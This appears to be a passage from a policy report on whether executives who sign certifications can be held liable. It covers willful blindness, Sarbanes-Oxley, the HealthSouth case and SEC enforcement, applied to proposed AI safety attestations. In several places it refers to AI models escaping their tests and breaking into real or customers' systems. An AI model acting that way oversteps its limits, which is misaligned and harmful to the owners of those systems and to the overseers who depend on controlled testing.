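In March 2025 a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025) reports that the company escaped liability because the jury also found that the government had suffered no damages. In *Opinion and Order*, Myerscough (2025) refused a new trial but noted that some other federal appeals courts allow civil penalties even when the government has lost nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A false statement about AI safety might never cost the government any money, so a certification rule modeled on the False Claims Act should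 penalize the false statement itself.

### The signer who never suspected anything

In Skilling's appeal, the Fifth Circuit discussed the earlier case of Ojebode. Officers had arrested him in Houston for importing heroin into the United States when his flight from Germany to Mexico stopped there. He said he had not known about the stop. The court reversed his conviction because nothing showed that he had tried to avoid learning where the plane would land, for example by refusing to look at the posted schedule. An executive who could have found an incident by having someone read the logs, but had no particular reason to think of it, is in much the same position.

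An inherited reporting system widens the gap. Suppose a chief executive who is worried about lawsuits tells her staff to pass upward only incidents that injured somebody, and then leaves. Her successor signs a certificate every quarter based on reports that are always empty. She deliberately kept the facts from reaching the top, but she isn't the one signing. Her successor did nothing to block the facts, and the empty reports give him no reason to suspect anything. Neither of them therefore meets both parts of the test for the false certificate.

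Sweeping statements reduce this problem slightly, because a small doubt about each case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. If the chance of a serious problem in any one run were 1 in 100,000, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one problem would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^141,006 ≈ 76%

An executive who understood this would think a certificate that "no run went wrong" was probably false. But the test depends on what the executive actually believed, and few executives will have done the calculation. A regulator could print the calculation on the form, which would make it harder for a signer to say the possibility never occurred to them.

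### Adding up what employees know

When no single person knows enough, a court can sometimes combine what several employees know. The best-known example is United States v. Bank of New England, decided in 1987 by the First Circuit, another federal appeals court. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount, but the bank did not report these withdrawals.

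The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide their work and information among employees. A court applying this theory to OpenAI could combine what one team saw in late May with what on-call staff learned from the alert in June.

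This theory would do little to make a chief executive ask questions, because it attributes the combined knowledge to the company and not to the person who signs. It is also weaker when a law requires more than knowledge. The bank's crime had to be willful, and in deciding whether it was, the jury could consider whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Other courts have been reluctant to extend the theory to fraud. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in a False Claims Act case against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor that had certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The judges worried that a jury could combine the innocent knowledge of several employees and find fraud in a company where nobody had done anything wrong. This is a fair objection to a finding of fraud,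 but a weaker one to a modest penalty for failing to connect what employees knew.

Combining what employees know also can't supply a fact that no employee has. At Anthropic, nobody had looked at the records of the incidents before July, so there was no knowledge to combine. It is less clear how the law should treat a case where monitoring software flags an incident and no employee reads the flag. Software isn't an employee, and the Bank of New England instruction covered what employees knew.

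### Is willful ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Philosophers have disagreed ever since about Browning's claim that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally blameworthy. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that it isn't true of every willfully ignorant person. They thought that even where it is true, convicting someone who didn't know under a law that requires knowledge conflicts with the principle that courts may punish only what the law forbids. Kennedy cited their article in his dissent.

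In 1999, the legal ethicist David Luban distinguished two kinds of deliberately ignorant people, foxes and ostriches. A fox intends to go ahead whatever the facts are and avoids them only to have an excuse, while an ostrich can't face what they might be. Luban thought the ostrich's guilt depends on what he would have done had he known. The executive who postponed the security manager's meeting until April is a fox if he would have hidden the incident anyway, and a less serious offender if he would have reported it once someone made him listen. This seems right as a moral judgment, but courts would find it very hard to apply because nobody can observe what he would have done.

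People can also have good reasons for staying ignorant. Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who knowingly helps him lie, and cited Deborah Hellman's article on people who are willfully blind for good reason. To protect patients, an AI developer may agree not to store a hospital's requests, and so choose not to know what the hospital's staff typed.

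In his 2019 book *Criminally Ignorant*, Alexander Sarch defends a position in between. He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before acting in ways that may harm others, and that willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only when they breach that duty seriously enough. On this view, the hospital contract involves no breach, but an executive who ignores a warning about a dangerous model commits a serious one.

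Sarch's approach suits certification better than the older debate about drug couriers does. Unlike a courier, an executive who signs a certificate tells the recipient that there is some basis for it, and the recipient may stop investigating as a result. The signer therefore has a stronger duty to check than most people have, which makes deliberate ignorance harder to excuse.

### Three executives and one false certificate

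Suppose three AI developers each had a critical safety incident in February, and in March each chief executive signed an unqualified statement that there had been none.

Abbott's head of security warned her that an agent might have broken into a customer's system during a test, and scheduled a review of the logs. Abbott canceled the review. Baker took over his company in January, received a monthly report that showed no incidents, and never asked how staff compiled it. Clarke asked his head of security whether there had been any incidents. Her team had misread the logs, so she told him there had been none.

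The table shows how they would fare under three standards. The last is the one in California's SB 53.

| | Knowledge, including willful blindness | Recklessness | Good faith and reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott cancels the review | Liable if she thought an incident highly probable | Liable | Liable |
| Baker never asks | Not liable | Not liable unless he saw a risk that the reports were incomplete | Liable if a reasonable executive would have asked |
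| Clarke is misinformed | Not liable | Not liable unless he doubted the answer | Not liable if he asked the right person the right question |

Under a knowledge standard, Abbott's liability depends on how strong the warning was. If her head of security said that a break-in was almost certain, a prosecutor would have a very strong case. If the estimate was one chance in four, Abbott was aware of a substantial risk but probably not of a high probability, though the Supreme Court has never attached a percentage to that phrase. She could also say that she needed the staff for more urgent work, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe her. Executives therefore have a reason to prefer vague warnings under a knowledge standard, but much less reason under a recklessness standard.

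Baker could be liable only under the third standard, and what counts as reasonable will change over time. Before July 2026, an executive might have argued that few people in the industry thought to check whether models were escaping from their tests. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models attacked real systems. A chief executive who read that news, wondered about his own company's tests and signed without asking might even be reckless. Baker would face little personal risk under SB 53, however, because its penalties fall on the company.

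Clarke has the best defense. In Skilling's appeal, the Fifth Circuit (2009) accepted that an executive who relies in good faith on subordinates honestly holds the opinion he expresses, even if it is mistaken. John Sham also asked an expert and got a wrong answer, but he lost because he had withheld the fact the expert needed. Clarke would have a similar problem if he had been suspicious of the company's internal models and told his head of security to check only its public products. If the head of security had lied to Clarke instead of making a mistake, a court could attribute her knowledge to the company, which might then be liable for a statement he signed in good faith.

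## What happened to executives who signed false Sarbanes-Oxley certifications?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime in 2002 for a chief executive or finance chief to certify a financial report they know to be false, but prosecutors have seldom charged anyone with it. The first chief executive they charged, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted even though all five of his former finance chiefs testified against him. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can bring civil cases on weaker proof, but it has almost never brought one over a false certification alone. Signers are more likely to lose pay, and some have to return it even if they did nothing wrong.

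### What the two officers sign

The Act created two certifications. Section 302 ordered the SEC to require one of them with every annual and quarterly report. The table follows the text in the U.S. Code.

| What the signer states | Limited to the signer's knowledge? |
|---|---|
| The signer has reviewed the report | No |
| The report contains no materially false statement and omits nothing needed to keep its statements from misleading | Yes |
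| The accounts fairly present the company's finances | Yes |
| The signers are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches the signers, and have evaluated them | No |
| The signers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in them | No |
| The report indicates whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation | No |

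The knowledge qualifier applies only to the two statements about accuracy, which an executive who has heard nothing about a fraud can truthfully sign. But the executive also states, without qualification, that the signers designed controls to bring material information to their attention. If the company has no such controls, that statement is false regardless of what the executive knew. This part of the form comes closest to imposing a duty to find out, but its weakness is that the signers evaluate their own controls.

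Section 906 requires a separate certification that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. The statute doesn't limit this certification to what the officer knows, although some companies add that qualifier. But the penalties apply only to officers who certify a report knowing that it falls short. They face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so "willfully."

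Sarbanes-Oxley sets a higher penalty for willfully certifying a false report than for knowingly certifying one. Salky and Rosman (2004), in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?*, explain that to prove willfulness prosecutors must also show that the signer knew the law prohibited the false certification. An executive who knew the accounts were wrong but thought the signature was a formality would face only the lower penalty. There can't be many such executives, since the certificate normally cites the criminal statute.

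Neither tier covers an executive who was only reckless. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a 2003 law review comment, argued that the crime should include recklessness, but Congress has not changed it. So Baker, the invented chief executive who never asked how his staff compiled their empty incident reports, would not have committed a crime under section 906 if the reports had been financial.

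### The HealthSouth fraud

Scrushy founded HealthSouth in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1984 and built it into a large chain of rehabilitation hospitals and surgery centers. Prosecutors alleged that its executives recorded as much as $2.7 billion in false revenue over six years. Each quarter, a group that called itself "the family" compared the company's real earnings with what Wall Street expected, then filled the gap with false entries. They kept many of the entries small so that outside auditors would not examine them.

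The SEC later alleged that in mid-2002 several senior HealthSouth officers, worried about the new certifications, raised the matter with Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, and that he agreed not to insist on inflating earnings in the future. If that is true, the prospect of signing changed the executives' plans. But they didn't correct the existing figures, since that would have exposed the fraud, and they signed anyway.

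Weston Smith, a former finance chief, went to the authorities in March 2003. William Owens, another finance chief who had briefly been chief executive, secretly recorded Scrushy for the FBI. Both men pleaded guilty that month to several crimes, including false certification.

A grand jury indicted Scrushy on 85 counts in October 2003. According to Salky and Rosman, three of the counts were under section 906. One concerned his own signature on the report for the second quarter of 2002. Another alleged that he caused the chief executive and chief financial officer at the time to certify the next quarter's false report. The third alleged that he tried to get the chief financial officer to certify an amended version in March 2003. Prosecutors can therefore use section 906 against someone who leaves the signing to others, at least if that person knows the report is false.

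All three counts fell under the 20-year tier. Scrushy asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that phrases such as "fairly presents" and "willfully certifies" were too vague for an executive to know what the law prohibited. Salky and Rosman expected him to fail. They pointed out that executives don't have to certify a report they know to be wrong, because the company can file it late. The fine for filing late was then $100 a day, though a fall in the share price might hurt the company much more.

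In November 2004, Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the challenge in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* and let the charge stand. She reasoned that courts and accountants had long experience with these phrases, and that a tax law with a similar structure had been in force since 1954. But she also accepted the government's own summary of what it had to prove, which set a very demanding standard. The government had to show that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew the law prohibited certifying it, and intended to break that law.

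### The acquittal and what followed

Scrushy's trial began in January 2005. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs (Aaron Beam, Michael Martin, Owens, Smith and Malcolm McVay) testified for the prosecution. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these men had committed the fraud, hidden it from him and then blamed him in return for lighter sentences. Scrushy did not testify. On 28 June 2005, the 21st day of deliberations, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

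Lawyers who followed the case explained Scrushy's acquittal mostly by factors other than whether he knew about the fraud. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, one litigator suggested that prosecutors had brought too many charges, which "all kind of blended together" on a 37-page verdict form. Others pointed to Scrushy's popularity in Birmingham, where he had given generously to charity and preached in churches before the trial. The main witnesses were admitted criminals with plea deals, and the prosecution had little documentary evidence tying him directly to the false entries.

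The jurors acquitted Scrushy of the fraud as well as of false certification, so their doubts were about the whole case, and the verdict doesn't show that section 906 is unworkable. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer quoted by The New York Sun, observed that if they had decided Scrushy knew about the fraud, a false certification would have followed logically. The case does show that ignorance can be a strong defense when the evidence of what an executive knew is mostly other people's memories of conversations.

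Scrushy did much worse in civil court. In 2006 Alabama's Supreme Court upheld an order that he repay about $48 million in bonuses, which HealthSouth had paid on the basis of profits it never made. He settled with the SEC in 2007 for $81 million and accepted a ban on running public companies. In 2009, after a trial without a jury, a state judge found that he had known about the fraud and taken part in it. The judge ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to show only that his involvement was more likely than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required of prosecutors. Scrushy still maintains that he didn't know about the fraud.

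A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the accounting fraud at HealthSouth, but he later went to prison for bribery. In 2006 another federal jury convicted him of bribing Alabama's former governor, Don Siegelman, for a seat on a state hospital board. The finance chiefs who had admitted their part in the accounting fraud and cooperated with prosecutors were also sentenced. Owens got five years in prison and Smith got 27 months.

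### How often prosecutors have used section 906

The best official count dates from 2007, when the Justice Department reported that the President's Corporate Fraud Task Force had obtained 1,236 convictions in five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Plourd reported that only three of the 53 finance chiefs were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley. By contrast, a securities fraud offense that the Act created had played a role in more than 50 cases.

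These figures leave out some prominent defendants, such as the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom, whose cases another team handled. "Direct violations" may also include parts of the Act other than section 906, and there is no matching figure for chief executives. Madigan likewise found in *SOX* that only a handful of cases under the Act had reached court after four years. No later official tally of section 906 cases seems to exist, so nobody can give a reliable conviction rate.

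Prosecutors have won at least one false certification case at trial. In June 2017 a New York jury convicted Brian Block, the former finance chief of the real estate company American Realty Capital Properties. He had put made-up numbers into the calculation of a profit measure that investors followed closely. Two of his six counts were for false certifications, and the others were for conspiracy, securities fraud and false filings. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

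In other cases, prosecutors have not used the false certification charge. In 2014, a Texas jury convicted two former executives of the medical device maker ArthroCare over a fraud that cost investors more than $400 million. The Justice Department listed the chief executive's crimes as conspiracy, wire fraud, securities fraud and false statements. An appeals court later ordered a new trial, and a second jury also convicted him.

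No well-known criminal case has rested on section 906 alone, probably because of the overlap that Hoeffner noticed. To prove the crime, prosecutors must show that the signer knew the report was wrong. If they can show that about someone who ran the company, they can usually also prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years. The certification charge is most useful against an executive who took no part in a fraud, learned about it afterwards and signed anyway, because prosecutors would not have to prove that this person planned to cheat anyone. But such an executive leaves much less evidence than one who gave orders.

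If there were a similar crime for false statements about AI models, prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving what the executive knew. An engineer might remember warning the chief executive in a corridor about an incident, and the chief executive might remember the conversation differently. A written record of what the signer saw before signing would help much more than a longer maximum sentence, and it would protect an honest signer whose staff had misled them.

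### The SEC's record

The SEC can act against an executive over a false certification without proving a crime. It implemented section 302 through Rule 13a-14, which Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, interpret as covering careless signers as well as dishonest ones. Only some of the certification's statements are qualified by "based on my knowledge", and the others can be false because the signer was careless. In a 2004 complaint described in Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, the SEC alleged that a chief executive named Kushner had signed both a company filing and its certification without reading either. If so, his statement that he had reviewed the report was false, whatever he knew about the accounts.

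That complaint also alleged forged auditors' reports and wildly inaccurate accounts, so it was hardly a test of carelessness alone. The Steinbergs found that certification charges usually come with other allegations. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), their summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the SEC has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and apparently only one solely over a knowingly false one. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions of any kind that accused a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule, compared with 784 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2023 alone.

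Most of the defendants ran very small companies. The Steinbergs write that actions against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, are "nearly nonexistent". Large companies may file fewer false reports, but they also have more layers of staff between the signer and the facts, and more money for lawyers. The Steinbergs think the SEC has deliberately chosen not to hold senior executives responsible for neglect.

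The SEC often settles certification claims for negligence, but the Steinbergs found that it brings a fraud claim if the executive refuses to settle. The settlements therefore don't show that the SEC would take an executive to trial for negligence alone. An officer who signs a false certification can also be banned from running public companies, which could be worse than a fine for a career executive. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) notes that the SEC can support such a ban by using the certification as evidence that the officer is unfit.

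Enforcement has weakened further since the Steinbergs' data ended. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts only 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than the year before. The SEC may reverse some of this decline. McGuireWoods reported in April 2026 that the agency's enforcement division had approval to create a group for auditing and Sarbanes-Oxley cases. It is too early to know whether that group will pursue executives who sign false certifications or mainly auditors.

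### Returning pay without personal fault

The SEC has had more success in recovering executives' pay. Under section 304 of the Act, if misconduct leads a company to correct its published accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must return any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts. They must also return any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The section doesn't specify whose misconduct counts.

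In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million. It did not accuse him of any part in the company's accounting fraud. Schreiber, Karron and Puri (2010), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Developments in 2009*, warned officers about the SEC's "new aggressive policy". Jenkins settled in 2011 for $2.8 million.

Five years later, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court endorsed the SEC's interpretation in a case about Basin Water, a California company that made water treatment systems. The SEC had accused its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, of reporting revenue the company hadn't earned. The trial judge ruled for both men. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reversed the judge on two points that matter to executives who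 sign certifications.

The trial judge had in effect treated Rule 13a-14 as requiring only that officers file a certificate, even a false one. The appeals court held that the SEC can also sue officers who certify false or misleading statements. Without that ruling, the SEC could not have sued officers in the western states directly under the rule for signing false certificates. The court also held that section 304 applies whether the misconduct was the signer's own or someone else's. It sent the case back for a jury trial without finding that Jensen or Tekulve had done anything wrong.

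Stock exchange rules from 2023 go further in some respects. Every company listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq must have a policy for recovering incentive pay from current and former executive officers when it corrects a material error in its accounts, even if nobody committed misconduct. The policy covers the three financial years before the correction, and the company may not insure or reimburse the executives for what they lose.

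Suppose a finance chief received a $3 million bonus for reaching a profit target, but corrected accounts show she had earned only $2 million. Under the exchange rules, she must return the extra $1 million even if the error was an innocent mistake by a junior accountant. Under section 304, she could owe the whole $3 million, but only if the error resulted from misconduct and she received the bonus in the relevant 12 months.

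Because ignorance is no defense, these rules give executives a reason to prevent errors they would not otherwise hear about. The incentive is less clear once an error exists, since an executive who suspects one may keep the money if nobody corrects the accounts. The rules would also do very little about AI safety. A company doesn't restate its accounts because a model escaped from a test, and the exchange rules don't cover shares that vest only because an executive stayed in the job. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long taken a salary of $1 and no bonus, so there would be almost nothing to recover from him.

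### Why a signature doesn't prove knowledge

Investors can also sue for securities fraud, and they have often tried to use certifications as evidence. To get past the first stage, they must allege facts that strongly suggest scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires. A signed certification seems to help them, because a claim of ignorance sounds implausible from an officer who stated that controls were in place to bring material information to top executives.

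Appeals courts have mostly rejected the argument that signing a false certification is enough to suggest fraud. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that because every listed company's officers sign the same form, this argument would let investors allege fraud whenever a company's accounts turned out to be wrong. The court held that a certification suggests guilt only if the signer had reason to know or suspect that the accounts were false, because of glaring irregularities or other red flags. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits soon took similar positions.

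This rule makes sense for fraud, since an officer who made an honest mistake didn't commit fraud. But it means that a false certification does little by itself to help investors win these lawsuits, because they need other evidence of what the officer knew. An executive is in a strong position if the record contains no red flags, even if the reason is that their reporting system never produces any. Investors could respond that the officer's statement about controls was false too, but they would still have to show that the officer knew that or was severely reckless about it.

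### Which AI developers these rules cover

The chief executives and finance chiefs of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already sign both certifications because their companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC. The same rules apply to a company that sells shares to the public once its registration statement takes effect, which is how they reach Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The registration statement doesn't include the certifications, which start with the company's first periodic report. Management of a new public company doesn't have to assess its controls over financial reporting until the second annual report.

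OpenAI is private, so its executives don't have to sign either Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Even at listed companies, the head of the AI laboratory doesn't sign unless they are also the chief executive or finance chief. Alphabet's two signers are responsible for a business with about $400 billion in annual revenue, and may know much less about a particular model than hundreds of their employees do.

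What executives certify about AI depends on the term "disclosure controls and procedures", which the SEC introduced in its rules. These are the systems a company uses to make sure that information it must disclose in its SEC reports is recorded, reaches senior management and is reported on time. They cover accounting as well as information for the sections on business risks, lawsuits and known trends, so they can cover facts about AI models. But they only have to capture information that the reports must contain, and whether a report must contain a fact depends largely on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important.

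The table applies that test to the kinds of facts that matter for an AI developer's attestation. Its entries are judgments about how the rules would probably apply, since courts have decided almost none of these questions.

| Fact | Within disclosure controls? |
|---|---|
| Revenue from a major AI product | Yes |
| A large customer leaves after a model causes damage | Yes, if the loss is material |
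| Thieves copy the weights of the company's best model | Almost certainly at a company that depends on that model |
| A state sues over the company's safety practices | Yes, if the case is material |
| A model breaks into another organization during a test | Only if the likely legal, commercial or reputational damage is material |
| The annual report describes how the company tests models | Yes, if a false description would matter to investors |
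| Staff skip a safety test that no SEC report mentions | Usually no |
| Staff use an unreleased model internally | Usually no |
| A small customer uses a model for something prohibited | Usually no |

The same event can therefore matter to investors at one company and not at another. An incident that leads customers to distrust Claude would threaten most of Anthropic's business, while a similar one at Google might hardly affect Alphabet's results. When Meta's models hacked real systems during tests, Sarbanes-Oxley required Meta's signers to know about it only if it was important enough to investors. Losses to the people whose systems were hacked count only if they also affect the company.

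A separate SEC rule requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule fits attacks on the company better than attacks by its models, because an incident must jeopardize the company's own information systems or the data on them. A company would have to report a material theft of model weights. It might not have to report a test in which a model escaped and damaged only someone else's system, even though the model ran on the company's computers.

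The SEC has occasionally used disclosure control rules to punish companies whose staff knew a fact that executives didn't, which is the failure most relevant here. In May 2019 a journalist told the title insurer First American that its website was exposing hundreds of millions of documents. Its executives issued public statements about the problem without knowing that its security staff had found it in January and had not fixed it. Although nobody had lied, the SEC charged the company with inadequate disclosure controls, and it settled in 2021 for $487,616. The case closely resembles OpenAI's situation in July, but the penalty was small for a company of First American's size and the executives paid none of it.

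In 2023 the SEC applied the same idea to workplace misconduct. It alleged that the game maker Activision Blizzard had warned investors that it depended on keeping talented staff, but had no system for collecting employees' complaints and considering whether to tell investors about them. Activision paid $35 million to settle this and a separate charge about whistleblowers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose annual report warns that its models could cause serious harm would need a system for reporting incidents to the people who write it.

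Courts have never given that reasoning much support. The SEC made a related claim against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, after the company's staff underrated two early warnings. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claim, finding that the company had a reasonable system for reporting incidents to management and that mistakes in using it didn't prove the system was defective. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. An AI developer with a sensible written procedure could use the same defense if an engineer filed a serious incident as an ordinary bug, and its chief executive could keep certifying the controls in good faith.

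## Did certification make companies' reports more accurate?

US companies' accounts became more reliable after 2002, but researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from executives' signatures. Companies admitted far more problems with the systems behind their accounts once auditors began checking them, and many of these companies had previously certified those systems as effective. In experiments, a well-worded oath makes people somewhat more honest about facts they already know, but many people avoid learning inconvenient facts when they can.

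### The sworn statements of summer 2002

On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom admitted its accounting fraud and a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to file sworn statements about their companies' reports (*Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*). Each officer could either sign a standard oath or explain under oath what would make it incorrect. The standard oath, in the SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), began with a qualifier: "To the best of my knowledge, based upon a review of the covered reports". The SEC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours.

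Most of the companies had to respond by 14 August, which gave researchers a natural experiment. If investors learned something new from the oath, a company's shares should have risen when its officers signed, and shares in companies that missed the deadline should have fallen the next day. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, tested this on 688 companies, found neither effect, and called certification a "non-event" for both groups. Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

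That explanation is plausible because few companies failed to certify. *SEC staff completes processing of CEO, CFO statements* lists 16, or 2.3% of those due. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that every company that failed to certify was either bankrupt or already in well-publicized accounting trouble.

Other researchers got different results from the same event. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that shares of certifying companies rose on average, and rose more at companies under investigation and at former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Hirtle found gains of 0.85% to 1% at 40 bank holding companies, with larger gains at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to value. Griffin and David Lont (2003) found that share prices moved more than usual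 around certification. Griffin also objected to comparing certifiers with non-certifiers, because most companies that missed the deadline filed eventually.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) judged in *SOX after Ten Years* that these studies used methods too different to reconcile. The positive results make sense, since an oath should reassure investors most where they had the most doubt. But share prices reflect only what investors believed, and some were wrong to feel reassured. HealthSouth's officers swore in August to an annual report that the SEC later alleged had overstated earnings by at least 4,700%.

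### Did the accounts improve?

In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Lobo and Zhou (2006) compared companies' reports from before and after certification began. They looked at accruals, the parts of profit that rest on judgment rather than on cash already paid or received, such as an estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. Researchers treat "discretionary" accruals, those larger than a company's business seems to explain, as a rough sign of manipulation. Lobo and Zhou found that discretionary accruals fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and that companies recorded losses faster than gains.

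Both changes point to more cautious reporting, which isn't quite the same as more accurate reporting. An executive afraid of prosecution might understate profit, which is also an error, though investors mind it less.

Later research mostly agrees that accounting improved. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act, including one that found manipulation through accruals rising from 1987 to 2002 and then falling significantly. Managers offset part of the fall through real earnings management, which means changing the business to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending. A chief executive who does this can honestly certify the accounts, because the company did spend less.

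It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. Nearly every listed company began certifying its reports at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of American companies that didn't. In the same few years, Congress created a regulator for auditors and barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Stock exchanges tightened their rules for boards, the SEC got a larger budget, and investors had just watched Enron and WorldCom collapse. Any of these could have made accountants more careful.

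*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (Vermeer, 2014) found that companies whose officers certified before they had to were less likely to inflate their earnings. This is weak evidence that certification made reports more accurate, because companies with honest accounts have less to fear from signing and may have been more willing to certify.

### What happened when auditors checked

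The effects of one of the 2002 reforms can be partly separated from those of the rest. Section 404 of the Act requires management to report on the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and theft in the accounts, and requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. It took effect for larger companies in November 2004. Companies worth less than $75 million got a delay, and Congress eventually exempted them permanently from the auditor requirement.

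Peter Iliev compared companies just above that line with companies just below it. Executives on both sides had to sign certifications, so any difference between the groups must have had another cause. Coates and Srinivasan report that the companies above the line had significantly lower accruals in 2004, which Iliev read as more conservative reporting. His result shows that section 404 had an effect beyond that of certification, at least for fairly small companies, but it doesn't measure the effect of certification alone.

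Executives' statements about their controls provide more evidence. Since late 2002, executives have had to report each quarter whether their companies' disclosure controls work. Compliance Week published the research firm Audit Analytics' counts of companies that admitted their controls did not work.

| Period | Companies reporting | Admitted ineffective controls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2002 | 4,853 | 27 | 0.6% |
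| 2003 | 5,333 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 2004 | 5,627 | 474 | 8.4% |
| 2005 | 5,830 | 860 | 14.8% |

Controls are very unlikely to have gotten that much worse in three years. Most of the 2004 admissions came in the last quarter, just as auditors began reporting on controls. Compliance Week also cites a 2005 report by the research firm Glass Lewis, which found that nearly every company with a deficiency under section 404 had earlier certified its controls as effective.

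Some of those executives may have been confused. Tim Leech, a consultant quoted in the article, said the rules were so unclear that "not even a well-intended person" could know what to disclose. He also said that companies had ignored parts of the certification because there was "no policeman per se". Whatever the reason, executives made very few admissions in two years of signing under threat of prison, and the number rose sharply after someone else checked.

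Auditors also missed problems. Rice, Weber and Wu studied 659 companies that corrected their published accounts between late 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that 134 of them had disclosed serious weaknesses in their controls before the correction, and another 314 admitted weaknesses only afterwards. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness, 30% had warned investors beforehand.

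That 30% is a rough estimate of the detection rate multiplied by the disclosure rate in practice, under a system with both certification and audits. It is probably too low for companies in general, because the sample excludes those that found a weakness and fixed it before their accounts went wrong. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, had also found that only a minority of companies like those in the sample disclosed their weaknesses in time, and that the share was falling.

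Companies that had given a warning fared worse after correcting their accounts than companies that had kept quiet. The SEC was about 6% more likely to act against them, investors were 5% to 10% more likely to bring a class action, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to lose their jobs. Rice and her colleagues controlled for the size of the error, though companies that gave warnings may have had worse problems in ways the data don't capture. They think this is because an executive who has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later to have been unaware of it. If so, the system penalized executives for recording what they knew.

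Compliance can also protect executives from being replaced. In *The certification effect of new legislation*, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2023) found that after 2002, companies that had to meet all of the Act's requirements became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive after correcting their accounts, while those with a temporary exemption became 45% more likely. They use "certification effect" to mean that meeting the law's standards serves as an endorsement of a company, which reduces the pressure on it to act when something goes wrong.

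### How sub-certification works

A chief executive can't check a large company's accounts alone, so most companies first ask subordinates to sign statements, called sub-certifications, that the executive relies on for their own certification. The law doesn't require sub-certifications, but companies adopted them quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a survey of 555 corporate finance officials, more than two-thirds of whom already had to certify the information they supplied.

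In a typical quarter, before the company files its report, the finance or legal department sends a form to the heads of business units and to managers responsible for areas such as tax, lawsuits and computer systems. Each manager reads the relevant part of the draft report, asks their own staff about it, and either signs the form or lists exceptions. A disclosure committee, usually made up of senior finance and legal staff, decides whether an exception requires a change to the report. The chief executive and finance chief then see the results and sign.

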